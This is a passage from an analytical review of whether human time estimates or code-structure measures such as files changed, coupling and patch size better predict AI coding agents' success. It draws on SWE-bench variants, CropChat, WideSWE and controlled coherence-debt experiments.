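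By September 2025, the strongest models could complete some very wide changes. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 solved more than 10% of tasks that required edits to ten or more files, while open-weight models solved almost none. Only about 20 to 30 tasks were that wide, so 10% is two or three successes. These runs also had a limit of $2 each, which may have reduced success most on wide changes because they require more reading and editing. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of all tasks under that limit and 41.8% in the main results.

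The newest evidence comes from *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, in which Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of developers working with AI assistants into a benchmark called CropChat. They grouped conversations and commits that served one goal, had a language model write a single request from the whole conversation, and generated hidden tests for it. They kept only changes of 100 to 5,000 lines outside the tests, which left 242 tasks from 61 repositories. Four models, each in three scaffolds, attempted every task three times, for 36 attempts per task.

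Of the 239 tasks with complete results, the agents solved 178 at least once and never solved the other 61.

| Property of the task | Median, solved at least once | Median, never solved | Within-repository correlation with success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the gold patch | 7 | 11 | −0.345 | −0.449 to −0.183 |
| Lines changed in the gold patch | 367.5 | 766 | −0.416 | −0.524 to −0.316 |
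| Characters in the request | 2,516.5 | 3,116 | −0.425 | −0.526 to −0.328 |

To calculate the correlations, Lu and colleagues ranked tasks by size and by the share of attempts that succeeded, then compared each task's ranks with the averages for its repository. A correlation of −1 would mean that the wider of two tasks in a repository always had the lower success rate. The correlation of −0.345 means that wider tasks tend to be harder, with many exceptions. Because the comparison is within repositories, this correlation can't come from some projects having both wide patches and difficult code. This is an important advantage over the pooled associations that Shayanfar and colleagues report.

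It is less clear that the number of files itself matters. The number of changed lines and the length of the request correlate at least as strongly with failure. The intervals overlap too much to rank the three, and Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the file count still matters among patches with the same number of lines. Request length is useful for forecasting because a forecaster can measure it before anyone writes the patch. But a model wrote these requests after seeing the whole conversation and the finished code. In 87.6% of tasks across this benchmark and a companion one from a company's private code, some requirements came from messages after the developer's first. The length of an ordinary first request may therefore predict failure much less well.

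### Why different benchmarks can't fix the limit

Half of the CropChat tasks that agents solved at least once involve seven or more files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved no tasks that wide 18 months earlier. Single runs also succeed fairly often on wide tasks, so the many attempts don't fully explain the improvement. Results on WideSWE, Wang and colleagues' benchmark of changes to more than one repository, also suggest that agents have improved on wide tasks.

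| Benchmark | Model and scaffold | Files in the gold patches | Success in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Live, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 3 or more | under 10% |
| SWE-bench-Live, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 7 or more | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, September 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-agent | 10 or more | over 10% |
| WideSWE, September 2026 | GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | median of 13 | 42.5% |
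| CropChat, November 2026 | Kimi K3, Codex | median of 8 | 39.3% |

I would not read a growth rate off this table, since the rows differ in much more than the date.

 

The file counts aren't equivalent because Zhang and colleagues excluded test files, while the counts for CropChat and WideSWE include them. Including test files raises the CropChat median only from seven files to eight, but the difference can be larger for individual tasks.

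Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is also more lenient than scoring a single run. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 36 attempts would produce at least one success 84% of the time. A task can therefore count as solved even if no configuration solves it reliably.

The wide tasks of 2026 may also be easier in other respects. CropChat's requests spell out the requirements in a median of about 350 words, compared with 157 in SWE-bench-Live. SWE-Bench Pro also supplies requirements and interfaces. When Deng and colleagues removed them, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, partly because the tests then rejected valid solutions that used other names. In addition, an AI wrote many of CropChat's gold patches, and work that one agent has already completed may suit other agents, however many files it touches. On 90 tasks from sessions that Lu and colleagues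 label as agent-only, 36.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 21.3% on 85 tasks from sessions in which the developer and the agent both wrote code.

Running old and new models on the same wide tasks would separate the effect of better agents from that of easier tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) comes closest to this by comparing ten agents on SWE-bench tasks. Success fell as agents edited more files, and it fell more steeply for older models than for newer ones. This is consistent with newer models being able to handle wider changes, but Oderinwale counted the files that the agents edited, not those in the gold patch. A struggling agent may edit extra files, so a high count can be a result of failure as well as a cause. The agents also accessed only about two files per task on average, so the results provide little evidence about changes to ten files.

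The width limit depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026) compares two scaffolds that both use Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Agentless, which finds the relevant code and then writes a patch in fixed stages, the model solved 3.77% of multi-file tasks. With RAIM, which drafts several designs and analyses what else each change would affect, the model solved 18.87%. These percentages are consistent with 2 and 10 successes on 53 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even so, a width limit measured with one scaffold may be of little use for predicting what the same model could do with another.

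### When every part has to work

Wide changes can fail more often even if no part of them is unusually hard. Suppose a change has $k$ parts, each part succeeds with probability $p$, and the parts succeed or fail independently. The benchmark counts the task as resolved only if every part works, so the chance of success is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ parts work}) = p^k$$

If an agent has a 0.9 chance of completing each part of a task, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.9 with one part, 0.73 with three and 0.48 with seven. Its success rate falls by almost half between one part and seven, although it is equally good at every part.

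The same formula explains how a limit on width could move quickly. If an agent has a 0.9 chance of getting each part right, its chance of finishing the whole change drops below 50% at seven parts. With a 0.95 chance per part, that happens at 14. Halving the rate of mistakes roughly doubles the number of parts an agent can handle, so a modest improvement in reliability could look like a new ability to make wide changes.

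As with SWE-smith's combined bugs, a decline in success as the number of files grows isn't by itself evidence that coupling is difficult for agents. Long tasks also usually have more parts than short ones. If the hours a person needs already reflect the number of parts, a file count might add little to a forecast based on those hours. It would add more if some parts take a person almost no time but are easy for an agent to miss.

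The same reasoning may explain why request length predicts failure on CropChat, where each request lists separate requirements and the tests check all of them. With more requirements, faulty tests are also more likely to reject correct work. Lu and colleagues audited 30 tasks whose tests they had revised, using a stronger model to judge whether patches were correct. The revised tests still rejected 34% of one model's correct patches and 49% of another's. Agents may therefore have solved some of the tasks recorded as never solved.

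The parts of a real task are rarely independent. In a mass rename, one correct search-and-replace command can fix all seven files, so the chance of finishing may stay near 0.9. A single misunderstanding can also make several parts fail together. In one WideSWE task, an agent had to pass error details between two services. The request called for a structured record, but the agent made both services treat the error as a plain name. The services were consistent with each other and passed the agent's own tests, but the change was wrong. An agent can also spend its effort on one part and neglect another. Another agent planned edits to two repositories, made 769 requests to its model while working on one of them, and never changed the other.

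### One change in several repositories

This arithmetic can be compared with the results of WideSWE because Wang and colleagues scored each repository separately and counted a task as solved only if every repository that had to change passed its tests. Of the 120 tasks, 107 require changes in two repositories and 13 in three. The best configuration, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI, had the following results.

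| | Two repositories | Three repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Success per repository | 63.1% | 66.7% |
| Whole-task success expected if repositories were independent | 39.8% | 29.6% |
| Actual whole-task success | 43.0% | 38.5% |

The agent did slightly better on each repository in the three-repository tasks but completed fewer of the tasks, as expected from multiplying the success rates for each repository. Actual success was higher than it would be if the repositories' results were independent, probably because some tasks are easy or hard throughout, so their repositories tend to pass or fail together.

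The comparison includes only 13 three-repository tasks, of which the agent solved 5. A sixth success would have raised the rate to 46%, above the rate for two repositories. The three-repository tasks are also all new features, while the two-repository tasks include 60 bug fixes. The published rates imply that the agent solved 21 of the 47 two-repository tasks that are new features, or 45%. The other six configurations also did worse with three repositories, but they attempted the same 13 tasks, and all six do worse overall on new features than on bug fixes.

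Agents usually seem to get close when they fail. GPT-5.6-sol completed at least one repository in 83% of all tasks. It failed eight three-repository tasks, but it edited all three repositories in seven of them and got two of the three right in five. It missed a necessary change in 38% of its 69 total failures, and in 59% it edited every repository but got something wrong. A tool that only listed the repositories to edit would therefore not fix most of these failures.

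Wang and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work by repository helps. On 89 tasks, they gave GPT-5.6-sol the same request either in one joint run with all the repositories available or in a separate run for each repository that had to change. Joint runs solved 40.4% of the tasks, and separate runs solved 36.0% while using about three times as many model requests. Separate runs did better on bug fixes (44.8% against 34.5%) but worse on features (31.7% against 43.3%).

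Separate runs mainly recovered work that the joint run had skipped. Of the repositories that failed in the joint run, 12 of the 20 it never edited passed in a separate run, compared with 5 of the 53 it edited incorrectly. But separate runs lacked information that the agent could look up in the joint run. In a task for the automation tool Ansible, code in one repository had to query a database defined in another. In the joint run, the agent read the definition and used the right table and field, but in the separate run it guessed both wrong.

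## Direct comparisons of human time and code structure on the same tasks

Researchers can compare human time with code structure directly on SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks has a gold patch, from which a program can compute spread and coupling, and a label giving developers' estimate of how long the fix would take. Results from many agents are also public. But the labels, patches and tests all have defects that affect the comparison.

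### How annotators estimated the time

The labels date from 2024, when 93 Python developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, with three developers on each task (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The developers also estimated how long a fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four time bands, each with an example, in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. The shares below come from *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024).

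| Time band | Example in the instructions | Share of the 1,699 tasks | Share of Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some assertions to a function | 24.5% | 38.8% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 53.3% | 52.2% |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function, or editing several files | 19.4% | 8.4% |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure issue that needs research and more than 100 changed lines | 2.8% | 0.6% |

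The time labels are estimates by annotators who had already read the gold patch and the tests, and nobody was timed doing the tasks. After reading a short solution, an annotator can judge how long it would take to write but has to guess how long it would take to find. Coupling should add the most time when people trace what else a change affects, so the labels may leave out some of the difficulty that structural measures try to capture.

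The examples in the instructions bias the labels in the opposite direction. They associate several files with one to four hours, so an annotator who hesitated between two bands could decide by counting the files in the patch. The label would then partly measure how many files the change touches, which would make human time look like a better predictor than it is and leave less for code structure to add to the prediction.

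Grouping time estimates into four bands also discards most of their information. Two randomly chosen Verified tasks have the same label 43% of the time, and each such tie counts as half in an AUC. A 15-minute task and a one-hour task can share a label, even though the hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon from the discussion of METR's curve would complete about 92% of 15-minute tasks and 77% of one-hour tasks. A file count that separated them would appear to add predictive information beyond human time, just as it can when timings are noisy.

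Verified also contains few long tasks. OpenAI kept as many tasks of over an hour as it could, but its filter for vague issues and unfair tests removed most of them. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were labeled as taking over an hour, and only 45 of those (12%) made it into Verified. Roughly 37% of the shorter tasks passed the filter. Long tasks among the 1,699 were therefore more likely to be defective, which could make agents fail on them for reasons unrelated to length.

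Code structure also varies little across the tasks in Verified. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that the median gold patch changes 7 lines in Verified, compared with 73.5 in the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that gold patches in Verified edit 1.20 files on average. Comparisons on Verified are therefore mostly between small local fixes and slightly larger ones.

### What the benchmark's scores still measure

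OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in about 82 tasks (59.4%). Some tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a particular function name, and others checked behaviour not described in the issue. For some tasks, all the frontier models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the gold patch or specific wording from the issue, so the models had seen those tasks in training.

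Models have improved since then. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports success rates between 64.0% and 89.4% for 18 models in one scaffold. The best model fails about 53 tasks, fewer than the number OpenAI found to be flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its tracking page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

A predictor of the latest models' failures on Verified may therefore mostly be predicting bad tests. This could make structural measures look better than time labels. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues with a function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Agents that fix only that issue fail, and the gold patch is larger than the described fix requires. A measure of patch size would correctly predict those failures even though coupling did not cause them. The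 time labels are less likely to reflect this problem because OpenAI told annotators to assume that someone had clarified any issue too ambiguous to solve.

The problem goes beyond this benchmark. OpenAI has since pointed out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so those tests can be too strict for other solutions. Results from older and weaker agents are more useful for comparing predictors, because a larger share of their failures comes from tasks with sound tests.

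### Time labels against file counts

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the success rates of three tools on the same 500 tasks, both by time label and by number of files. Two of the tools, OpenHands and Anthropic's Tools + Claude, were coding agents, and the third, Agentless, was a fixed pipeline. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The published rates imply that 71 of the gold patches edit more than one file.

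| Tool | All tasks | Gold patch edits several files |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 25.3% |
| Tools + Claude | 49.0% | 11.3% |
| Agentless | 50.8% | 18.3% |

On one-file tasks, the three tools each solved 55% to 58%. Success also fell as the labeled time increased. OpenHands solved 44% of the tasks labeled 15 minutes to an hour, and the three tools each solved between 13% and 20% of those labeled over an hour. Given its overall rate, OpenHands must have solved about 73% of the tasks labeled under 15 minutes.

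Based on these figures, the time label predicts OpenHands' success with an AUC of about 0.68 when the two longest bands are merged. Whether the patch edits one file or several predicts it with an AUC of about 0.58. On this evidence, rough estimates of human time predict success better than a rough measure of how widely a patch is spread across files.

However, the comparison favors the time label over code structure, because only 71 tasks have a patch with several files. Even if OpenHands had failed all of them, the AUC of the file measure would have been only 0.65, while the time label could have reached 0.89. A measure with more levels, such as the number of hunks or changed lines, might do much better than 0.58, but Liu and colleagues did not test one against the labels.

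They also report the two predictors separately, so their results don't show whether the number of files matters among tasks with the same time label. Suppose the label alone determines how often OpenHands solves a task. If the 71 tasks with multi-file patches included all 45 tasks of over an hour, and the other 26 were in the band below, OpenHands would solve 25% to 29% of the 71. It actually solved 25.3%, so the labels could account for the whole drop. If the 71 included only 22 of the tasks of over an hour, and the other 49 were in the band below, the expected rate would be 35% to 37%, and the number of files would seem to matter in its own right. The labels, patches and results are all public, so anyone could check which case is closer to the truth.

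Liu and colleagues also show that the gold patch can exaggerate how many files a task requires changing. Agentless solved 13 of the 71 tasks for which the developers had edited several files, and in 12 of those 13 it edited only one. It almost never edited more than one file, so these are the tasks where a narrow fix happened to be enough. The tests may also have missed something that the developers' wider change handled. Still, at least 12 of the 71 tasks have a one-file solution that passes the tests. The number of files in the gold patch is therefore an error-prone measure of how many a task requires changing, as the label is of the time a task takes.

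Their analysis of 150 failed tasks suggests that both predictors miss how hard it is to locate an error. In one SymPy task, a function crashed because code in another file had wrongly passed it an empty list of values, and the tool patched the function instead of the code that called it. Even on tasks labeled as taking under 15 minutes, 41% of OpenHands's failures involved looking in the wrong place. Annotators who had already seen the right place would have had trouble accounting for this difficulty in their time estimates.

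### Small, quick fixes that defeated every agent

Some tasks look easy by both measures, yet every agent fails them. In the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, all 19 agents failed twelve tasks with very small patches. Annotators had estimated that four of these would take under 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour. The agents' solve rates across all tasks ranged from 15% to 79%. If agents failed independently, the chance that all 19 would fail an average task would be about one in 50 million, so something about these tasks must have caused the shared failures.

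One of the twelve is the matplotlib task described earlier, in which the saving code stores a resolution that the display code has already doubled. The developers' fix restores the original value just before saving. It changes three lines in one place, so its entropy is zero and every count of its spread except the line count is at its minimum. The task's time label is under 15 minutes.

The best agent worked on this task for 61 steps. It opened the right file and understood that the resolution was doubling, but it edited four files of display code to try to stop the doubling. The doubling was intended, and only the saved value was wrong. To see this, a programmer has to know that two distant parts of the program use the same number for different purposes. Stevens and colleagues worried about shared variables of this kind. An import graph can show that one module uses another, but not that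 both rely on what a particular number means. Past commits might have revealed the link if developers had changed the display and saving code together. None of the study's 90 features measures imports or co-change, so the study doesn't show whether either would have flagged the task.

The task also doesn't prove that human time would have failed as a predictor, because the label is an estimate by people who had seen the three-line answer. An engineer who started from the bug report might have spent hours in the display code, as the agent did, and a timed attempt would have included those hours.

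According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, the best agent made a similar error in ten of the twelve tasks. It changed code at the wrong level, for instance where a symptom appeared instead of where it began. In the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix or lacked knowledge of the typesetting language TeX. Flawed tests are a competing explanation for these failures. If the tasks were flawed at the rate OpenAI found in its audit, about seven of the twelve would be unfair. In one Django task, Mehtiyev and Assunção describe the gap as one between the fix proposed in the issue and a redesign, so an agent that followed the issue would have failed.

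Their conclusion that such cases "invalidate" the link between patch complexity and difficulty goes too far. Of the 29 tasks that every agent solved, 25 have a one-file patch of at most ten lines, compared with only 12 of the 55 that no agent solved. Those 12 show that patch size misses some causes of difficulty, but it still carries information. Patch size seemed useless in their closer comparison because they compared only tasks with small patches, which differ little in size.

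### Controlling for difficulty

In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) found that larger patches failed more often, but this link disappeared when they added another predictor. Their agent, built on a small open-weight model, solved 374 of the 500 tasks in Verified. It succeeded 81.7% of the time when its patch changed one to four lines, and 41.7% when the patch changed more than 100. Patch size correlated with success more strongly than any other single feature, but the correlation was only −0.197, so it explained about 4% of the variation in outcomes.

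Like Oderinwale's file counts, this patch size describes the agent's own work, so it can be a result of failure. In the matplotlib task, for example, the developers edited one file and the agent edited four. The way Bahrami and colleagues chose their patches may also have strengthened the link between patch size and failure. They ran the agent eight times per task, scored the eight patches on tests that the runs had written, and submitted the one with the best score, or the shortest of the best if several tied. Ties occurred on 304 of 495 tasks. If they were more common on easy tasks, where most runs find a working solution, this rule would have shortened patches mainly where success was already likely. Forecasters also couldn't use this measure, because the patch doesn't exist until the agent has finished.

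Bahrami and colleagues then fitted a model that also included how other AI systems had done on each task. Those results were the strongest predictor, and patch size was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that hard tasks lead to both larger patches and more failures, and that patch size doesn't independently cause failure.

Structure may still matter, because other systems' results already reflect everything that makes a task hard for AI, including any coupling. Suppose a change fails because 18 modules depend on the code it touches. The other systems will fail on it too, so once the model includes their results, a count of those modules adds little, even though the dependence caused every failure. The analysis tests whether patch size affects this agent more than it affects others. A forecaster wants to know whether structure improves predictions based on human time, which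 requires a model that includes human time instead of other systems' results.

### Why the two predictors overlap

Human time and structure are hard to separate because wide or coupled changes also tend to take people longer. Yang and colleagues trained a model to rate the difficulty of SWE-smith tasks, and its accuracy gives a rough idea of the overlap. Given the issue and the patch, the model matched a three-level version of OpenAI's time labels about three quarters of the time. If the levels were under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour, always guessing the middle one would be right about 53% of the time. The issue and patch therefore help considerably in predicting the label, but the model could have used the issue's wording and the code's content as well as the patch's structure.

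The overlap between human time and code structure limits what we can conclude from a strong structural predictor. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) uses the broadest set of structural measures so far. It predicts the share of agents that fail each task from 151 features, which include fan-in, fan-out and past changes to the files, as well as the size of the patch, the tests and the wording of the issue. On 2,594 tasks in four benchmark partitions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was between 0.476 and 0.621 on partitions left out of training. Rankings by difficulty therefore carry over from one benchmark to another to a useful degree. But we would expect this result whether structure contained information beyond human time or the features were a detailed proxy for it.

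None of these studies combines human time and code structure in one model and tests it on new tasks. Liu and colleagues tabulate the two separately. Mehtiyev and Assunção list the labels of their twelve tasks but test features one at a time. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Al-Haque and Johnson include human time in their statistical models.

### The missing test

The test would compare four models on the same runs. Each predicts the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $j$ succeeds at task $i$.

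$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Agent only:}\quad & \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j \\
\text{Human time:}\quad & \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - f(\log t_i) \\
\text{Structure:}\quad & \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - g(s_i) \\
\text{Both:}\quad & \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - f(\log t_i) - g(s_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the agent's ability, $t_i$ is the time the task takes people, and $s_i$ is a list of structural measures such as the number of files, the fan-in of the changed modules and how often their files changed together in the past. The functions $f$ and $g$ should be allowed to be nonlinear, so that the structural measures don't appear predictive merely because they correct the errors of a linear fit.

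The four models should be tested on repositories that weren't used to fit them, so that structural measures can't improve predictions just by identifying the project. A researcher would set aside all tasks from one group of repositories, fit the models to the remaining tasks, predict the results for the tasks set aside, and repeat this with other groups until every repository has been set aside once.

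The score should be log loss, which penalizes a confident mistake heavily. For $n$ runs with outcomes $y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum \left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

If a model predicts a 90% chance of success for a run, the run adds 0.11 to the log loss sum when it succeeds and 2.30 when it fails. With a 60% forecast, it adds 0.51 when it succeeds and 0.92 when it fails. A lower sum is better. Like the Brier score, log loss reflects calibration as well as ranking.

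Each claim about structure then corresponds to one comparison.

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Structure predicts success at all | Structure has a lower loss than agent only |
| Structure predicts better than human time | Structure has a lower loss than human time |
| Structure adds to human time | Both together have a lower loss than human time |

Suppose the losses were 0.62 for agent only, 0.55 for human time, 0.58 for structure and 0.53 for both. Structure would then improve predictions both on its own and when added to human time, but human time would be the better predictor. Adding structure to human time would help only slightly, raising the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes from 57.7% to 58.9%. If instead the model with both did no better than structure alone, forecasters could stop timing people, at least for tasks of this kind.

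Comparing two more models should show whether coupling helps predict agent success or only size does. The first would use human time and the number of changed lines, and the second would add fan-in and co-change. If the second predicted no better, the predictive value of "structure" would come from patch length.

A rough version of the test needs no new agent runs. OpenAI published three developers' judgements of each task, so a researcher can see how much they disagreed and allow for that noise. Lee and colleagues count 125 agent configurations with results on all 500 tasks in Verified. They also found that the tasks' order of difficulty is nearly the same for older and newer agents, with a correlation of 0.921, so old results are still useful for judging which tasks are hard.

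The rough version couldn't settle much, though. Allowing for disagreement among the three annotators doesn't remove an error they all share, such as misjudging a search because they had seen the answer. Verified's tasks also come from very few repositories. When Bahrami and colleagues resampled whole repositories instead of single tasks, the 95% confidence interval for their agent's success rate widened from about 8 percentage points to 13. With that much uncertainty, a difference of 0.02 in log loss could easily be too small to detect.

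A convincing comparison would need tasks from many repositories, a fair number of wide changes, tests checked by independent reviewers, and timed attempts by engineers who haven't seen the solution. Timing three successful 90-minute attempts at each of 300 tasks would take 1,350 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts. The researcher should run the comparison twice, once with structure measured from the gold patch and once with structure predicted from the request and the existing code, since a forecaster has only those two.

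## Experiments that manipulate coupling and available information

Even a careful comparison of human time and code structure would not show whether coupling causes agents to fail, because heavily imported modules may also be older or receive vaguer requests. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one factor while keeping the task the same.

Knowing why agents fail on coupled code would also help a forecaster judge how long the correlation between coupling and failure will last. A better search tool could remove most of the correlation if agents fail because they overlook facts in other files, but it would change little if coupled code requires harder reasoning.

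### Coherence debt

Mohammadi and colleagues ran the most direct experiments so far. They describe a task as a coupled-fact graph, whose nodes are the facts that matter to the change, such as function names, configuration values, migration rules and what the tests expect. Two facts are linked if relying on or changing one requires the other to stay consistent with it. The graph can connect files that have no import between them, because a written rule or a test can also create a link.

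An agent can have a needed fact in two ways. The fact may be in its recent context, because the agent read it or someone put it in the prompt, or the model may remember it from training. Mohammadi and colleagues call the number of needed facts that are in neither place the coherence debt of an edit:

$$D_i = \left| C_i \setminus (R_i \cup K) \right|$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of facts that edit $i$ needs, $R_i$ is the set in recent context when the agent makes the edit, and $K$ is the set the model remembers.

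Suppose an agent renaming the "timeout" setting from the opening example has reached a module that passes the value to a public networking library. The agent needs four facts to make the edit.

| Fact | In recent context? | In the model's memory? |
|---|---|---|
| The new name is "request_timeout_ms" | Yes, from the request | No |
| The new value is in milliseconds | Yes, from the request | No |
| The networking library expects seconds | No | Yes |
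| In this project, a value of 0 means "no limit" | No | No |

Three of the four facts are available, so the debt is 1. The agent will probably divide the value by 1,000, which works until someone sets it to 0 and every request times out immediately. If the agent had first opened the file that explains what 0 means, the debt would be 0. If the library were a company's private code that the agent hadn't read, the debt would be 2. The gold patch and the import graph could be identical in all three cases, so no measure of spread or fan-in would distinguish them.

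### Supplying and withholding facts

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether missing facts cause failure by inventing four software libraries, each in a different programming language, and asking models to update code from version 1 to version 2. Each task had three files to edit and 12 requirements that a program could check. In 154 trials, models from seven families got a description of the task but no files or tools, and they met none of the requirements. In another 300 trials, models from five of those families also got the list of changes and the source files in the prompt. They met at least 9 of the 12 requirements in 299 trials and all 12 in 213.

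This result is almost inevitable, since nobody can guess the names in an invented library. Mohammadi and colleagues treat it mainly as a calibration. It confirms that the tasks are easy once the facts are available. The checks look for specific text in the files, so a model could do well largely by copying the rules it had just read.

Their rename experiment is more informative. It used Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data that models have seen often in training. The researchers asked models to update two applications to Pydantic's second version without seeing any files, and the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests in 32 of 36 trials. The researchers then renamed the library and its main parts, which left the program's behaviour unchanged but made what the models had learned about Pydantic much less useful. After the renaming, the models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of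 70 trials. Although the structure of the task was nearly the same, 29 more tests failed because the models could no longer rely on what they had learned.

The failures also coincided across all seven model families. This suggests why agents from different companies fail the same SWE-bench tasks much more often than chance would predict. They may lack the same facts because they learned from much the same public code.

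To measure how much harm each missing fact causes, Mohammadi and colleagues built tasks from eight groups of three Python files. Each group depended on one secret number stored in a separate file, and four tests checked the group's code. They removed the number for some groups and kept it for the others.

| Groups with the number removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed, out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

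Each missing number caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. The failures were unlikely to spread further because the groups didn't depend on one another. In a real program, one wrong fact about a shared module could break code throughout the project. If a benchmark required every test to pass, an agent that lacked one number out of eight would fail the whole task, even though it had done seven eighths of the work.

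Whether an agent stopped when it lacked a fact depended mostly on the model. With all eight numbers removed, Claude Opus reported that it could not proceed in all 8 trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 2 of 8. GPT-5 never did so in 8 trials and produced a wrong change each time. With some models, a missing dependency may therefore go unnoticed until a test fails. Whether an agent asks for missing information could affect its success on coupled tasks as much as its ability to search.

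### Distance from the edit

Spread would matter by itself if agents had trouble using a fact they read long before the edit. To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote prompts that gave a fact, then varying amounts of irrelevant text, then an instruction that required the fact. Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 24 trials at every distance up to 128,000 characters, and in none of 24 when the fact was withheld. Two models without tools did equally well at distances up to 200,000 characters.

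In a related test, agents read 16 rules once and then worked through up to 96 unrelated tasks. They followed every rule to the end without rereading it. The tasks were easy enough for every run to succeed, so the results rule out a large effect of distance within the agent's context but not a small one. The test did not measure the effect of distance between files.

If this holds for ordinary work, an agent that has found everything it needs shouldn't fail because a patch has a large gap between hunks or spans many directories. These measures could still predict failure, because an agent is more likely to miss relevant facts when they are scattered. *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers* (2025) provides some evidence that finding the links is the hard part. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, had an F1 score of 0.918 when verifying whether code had a coupling problem, but only 0.230 when identifying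 such problems without guidance. (F1 combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of real problems reported, and 1 is perfect.)

Agents can choose worse code even when they have every relevant fact. Mohammadi and colleagues also gave agents a written coding standard that contradicted the code already in the repository. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard, even when it prescribed worse code. Coherence debt was zero in these trials because the agents had both sources in view, so the measure does not detect when two visible sources disagree.

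### Splitting coupled work among agents

Researchers can also manipulate the effect of coupling by dividing a task among several agents. When different agents make edits that depend on the same facts, each may lack something the other knows. Mohammadi and colleagues compared splitting the work with giving it all to a single agent, both on the Pydantic update, whose parts depend on one another, and on a set of 12 independent fixes.

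| Task and arrangement | Claude Code successes | Codex successes |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled update, work split | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Coupled update, one worker | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Independent fixes, work split | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Independent fixes, one worker | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Codex's results fit the prediction that splitting hurts only coupled work. But if splitting made no difference and Codex's five successes in nine runs of the coupled update fell at random, all three one-worker runs would still succeed about 12% of the time. Claude Code's results changed little when the work was split. The independent fixes were so easy that every run succeeded, and splitting might still hurt on harder independent work. Mohammadi and colleagues call these runs exploratory and don't base any main claim on them.

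Their test of irrelevant material is equally small. Extra documents that agents could ignore seemed harmless, as Claude Code succeeded in 2 of 3 runs and Codex in 3 of 3. When the researchers put irrelevant code inside files that the agents had to edit, Claude Code succeeded in only 1 of 6 runs and Codex in 2 of 6. These are the same runs as the split runs in the table, so they aren't separate evidence. The one-worker runs apparently used the padded files too, and Codex succeeded in all three, so the padding alone didn't make it fail.

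A larger experiment gives more support to dividing work according to coupling. In *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) had agents built on GPT-5 mini write 28 small Python projects from specifications. Their system, Co-Coder, plans which files will import which, gives closely connected files to the same agent, and starts each file once the files it depends on are finished.

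| Arrangement | Tests passed, 10 smaller projects | Tests passed, 18 larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for the whole project | 56.8% | 20.1% |
| One agent per file, all at once | 57.7% | 23.3% |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 34.1% |

Using one agent per file cost 44% to 60% more than using a single agent and barely improved the results, partly because agents working at the same time wrote code that didn't fit together. Co-Coder's advantage over a single agent was larger in projects with more imports per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 of the larger projects). With so few projects, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.9.

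These results don't isolate coupling either. Compared with one agent per file, Co-Coder changes both how files are grouped and the order of work, so the order may account for some of the gain. Co-Coder also beat a single agent that kept all the files together. If separating coupled files were the only problem, the single agent should have done at least as well.

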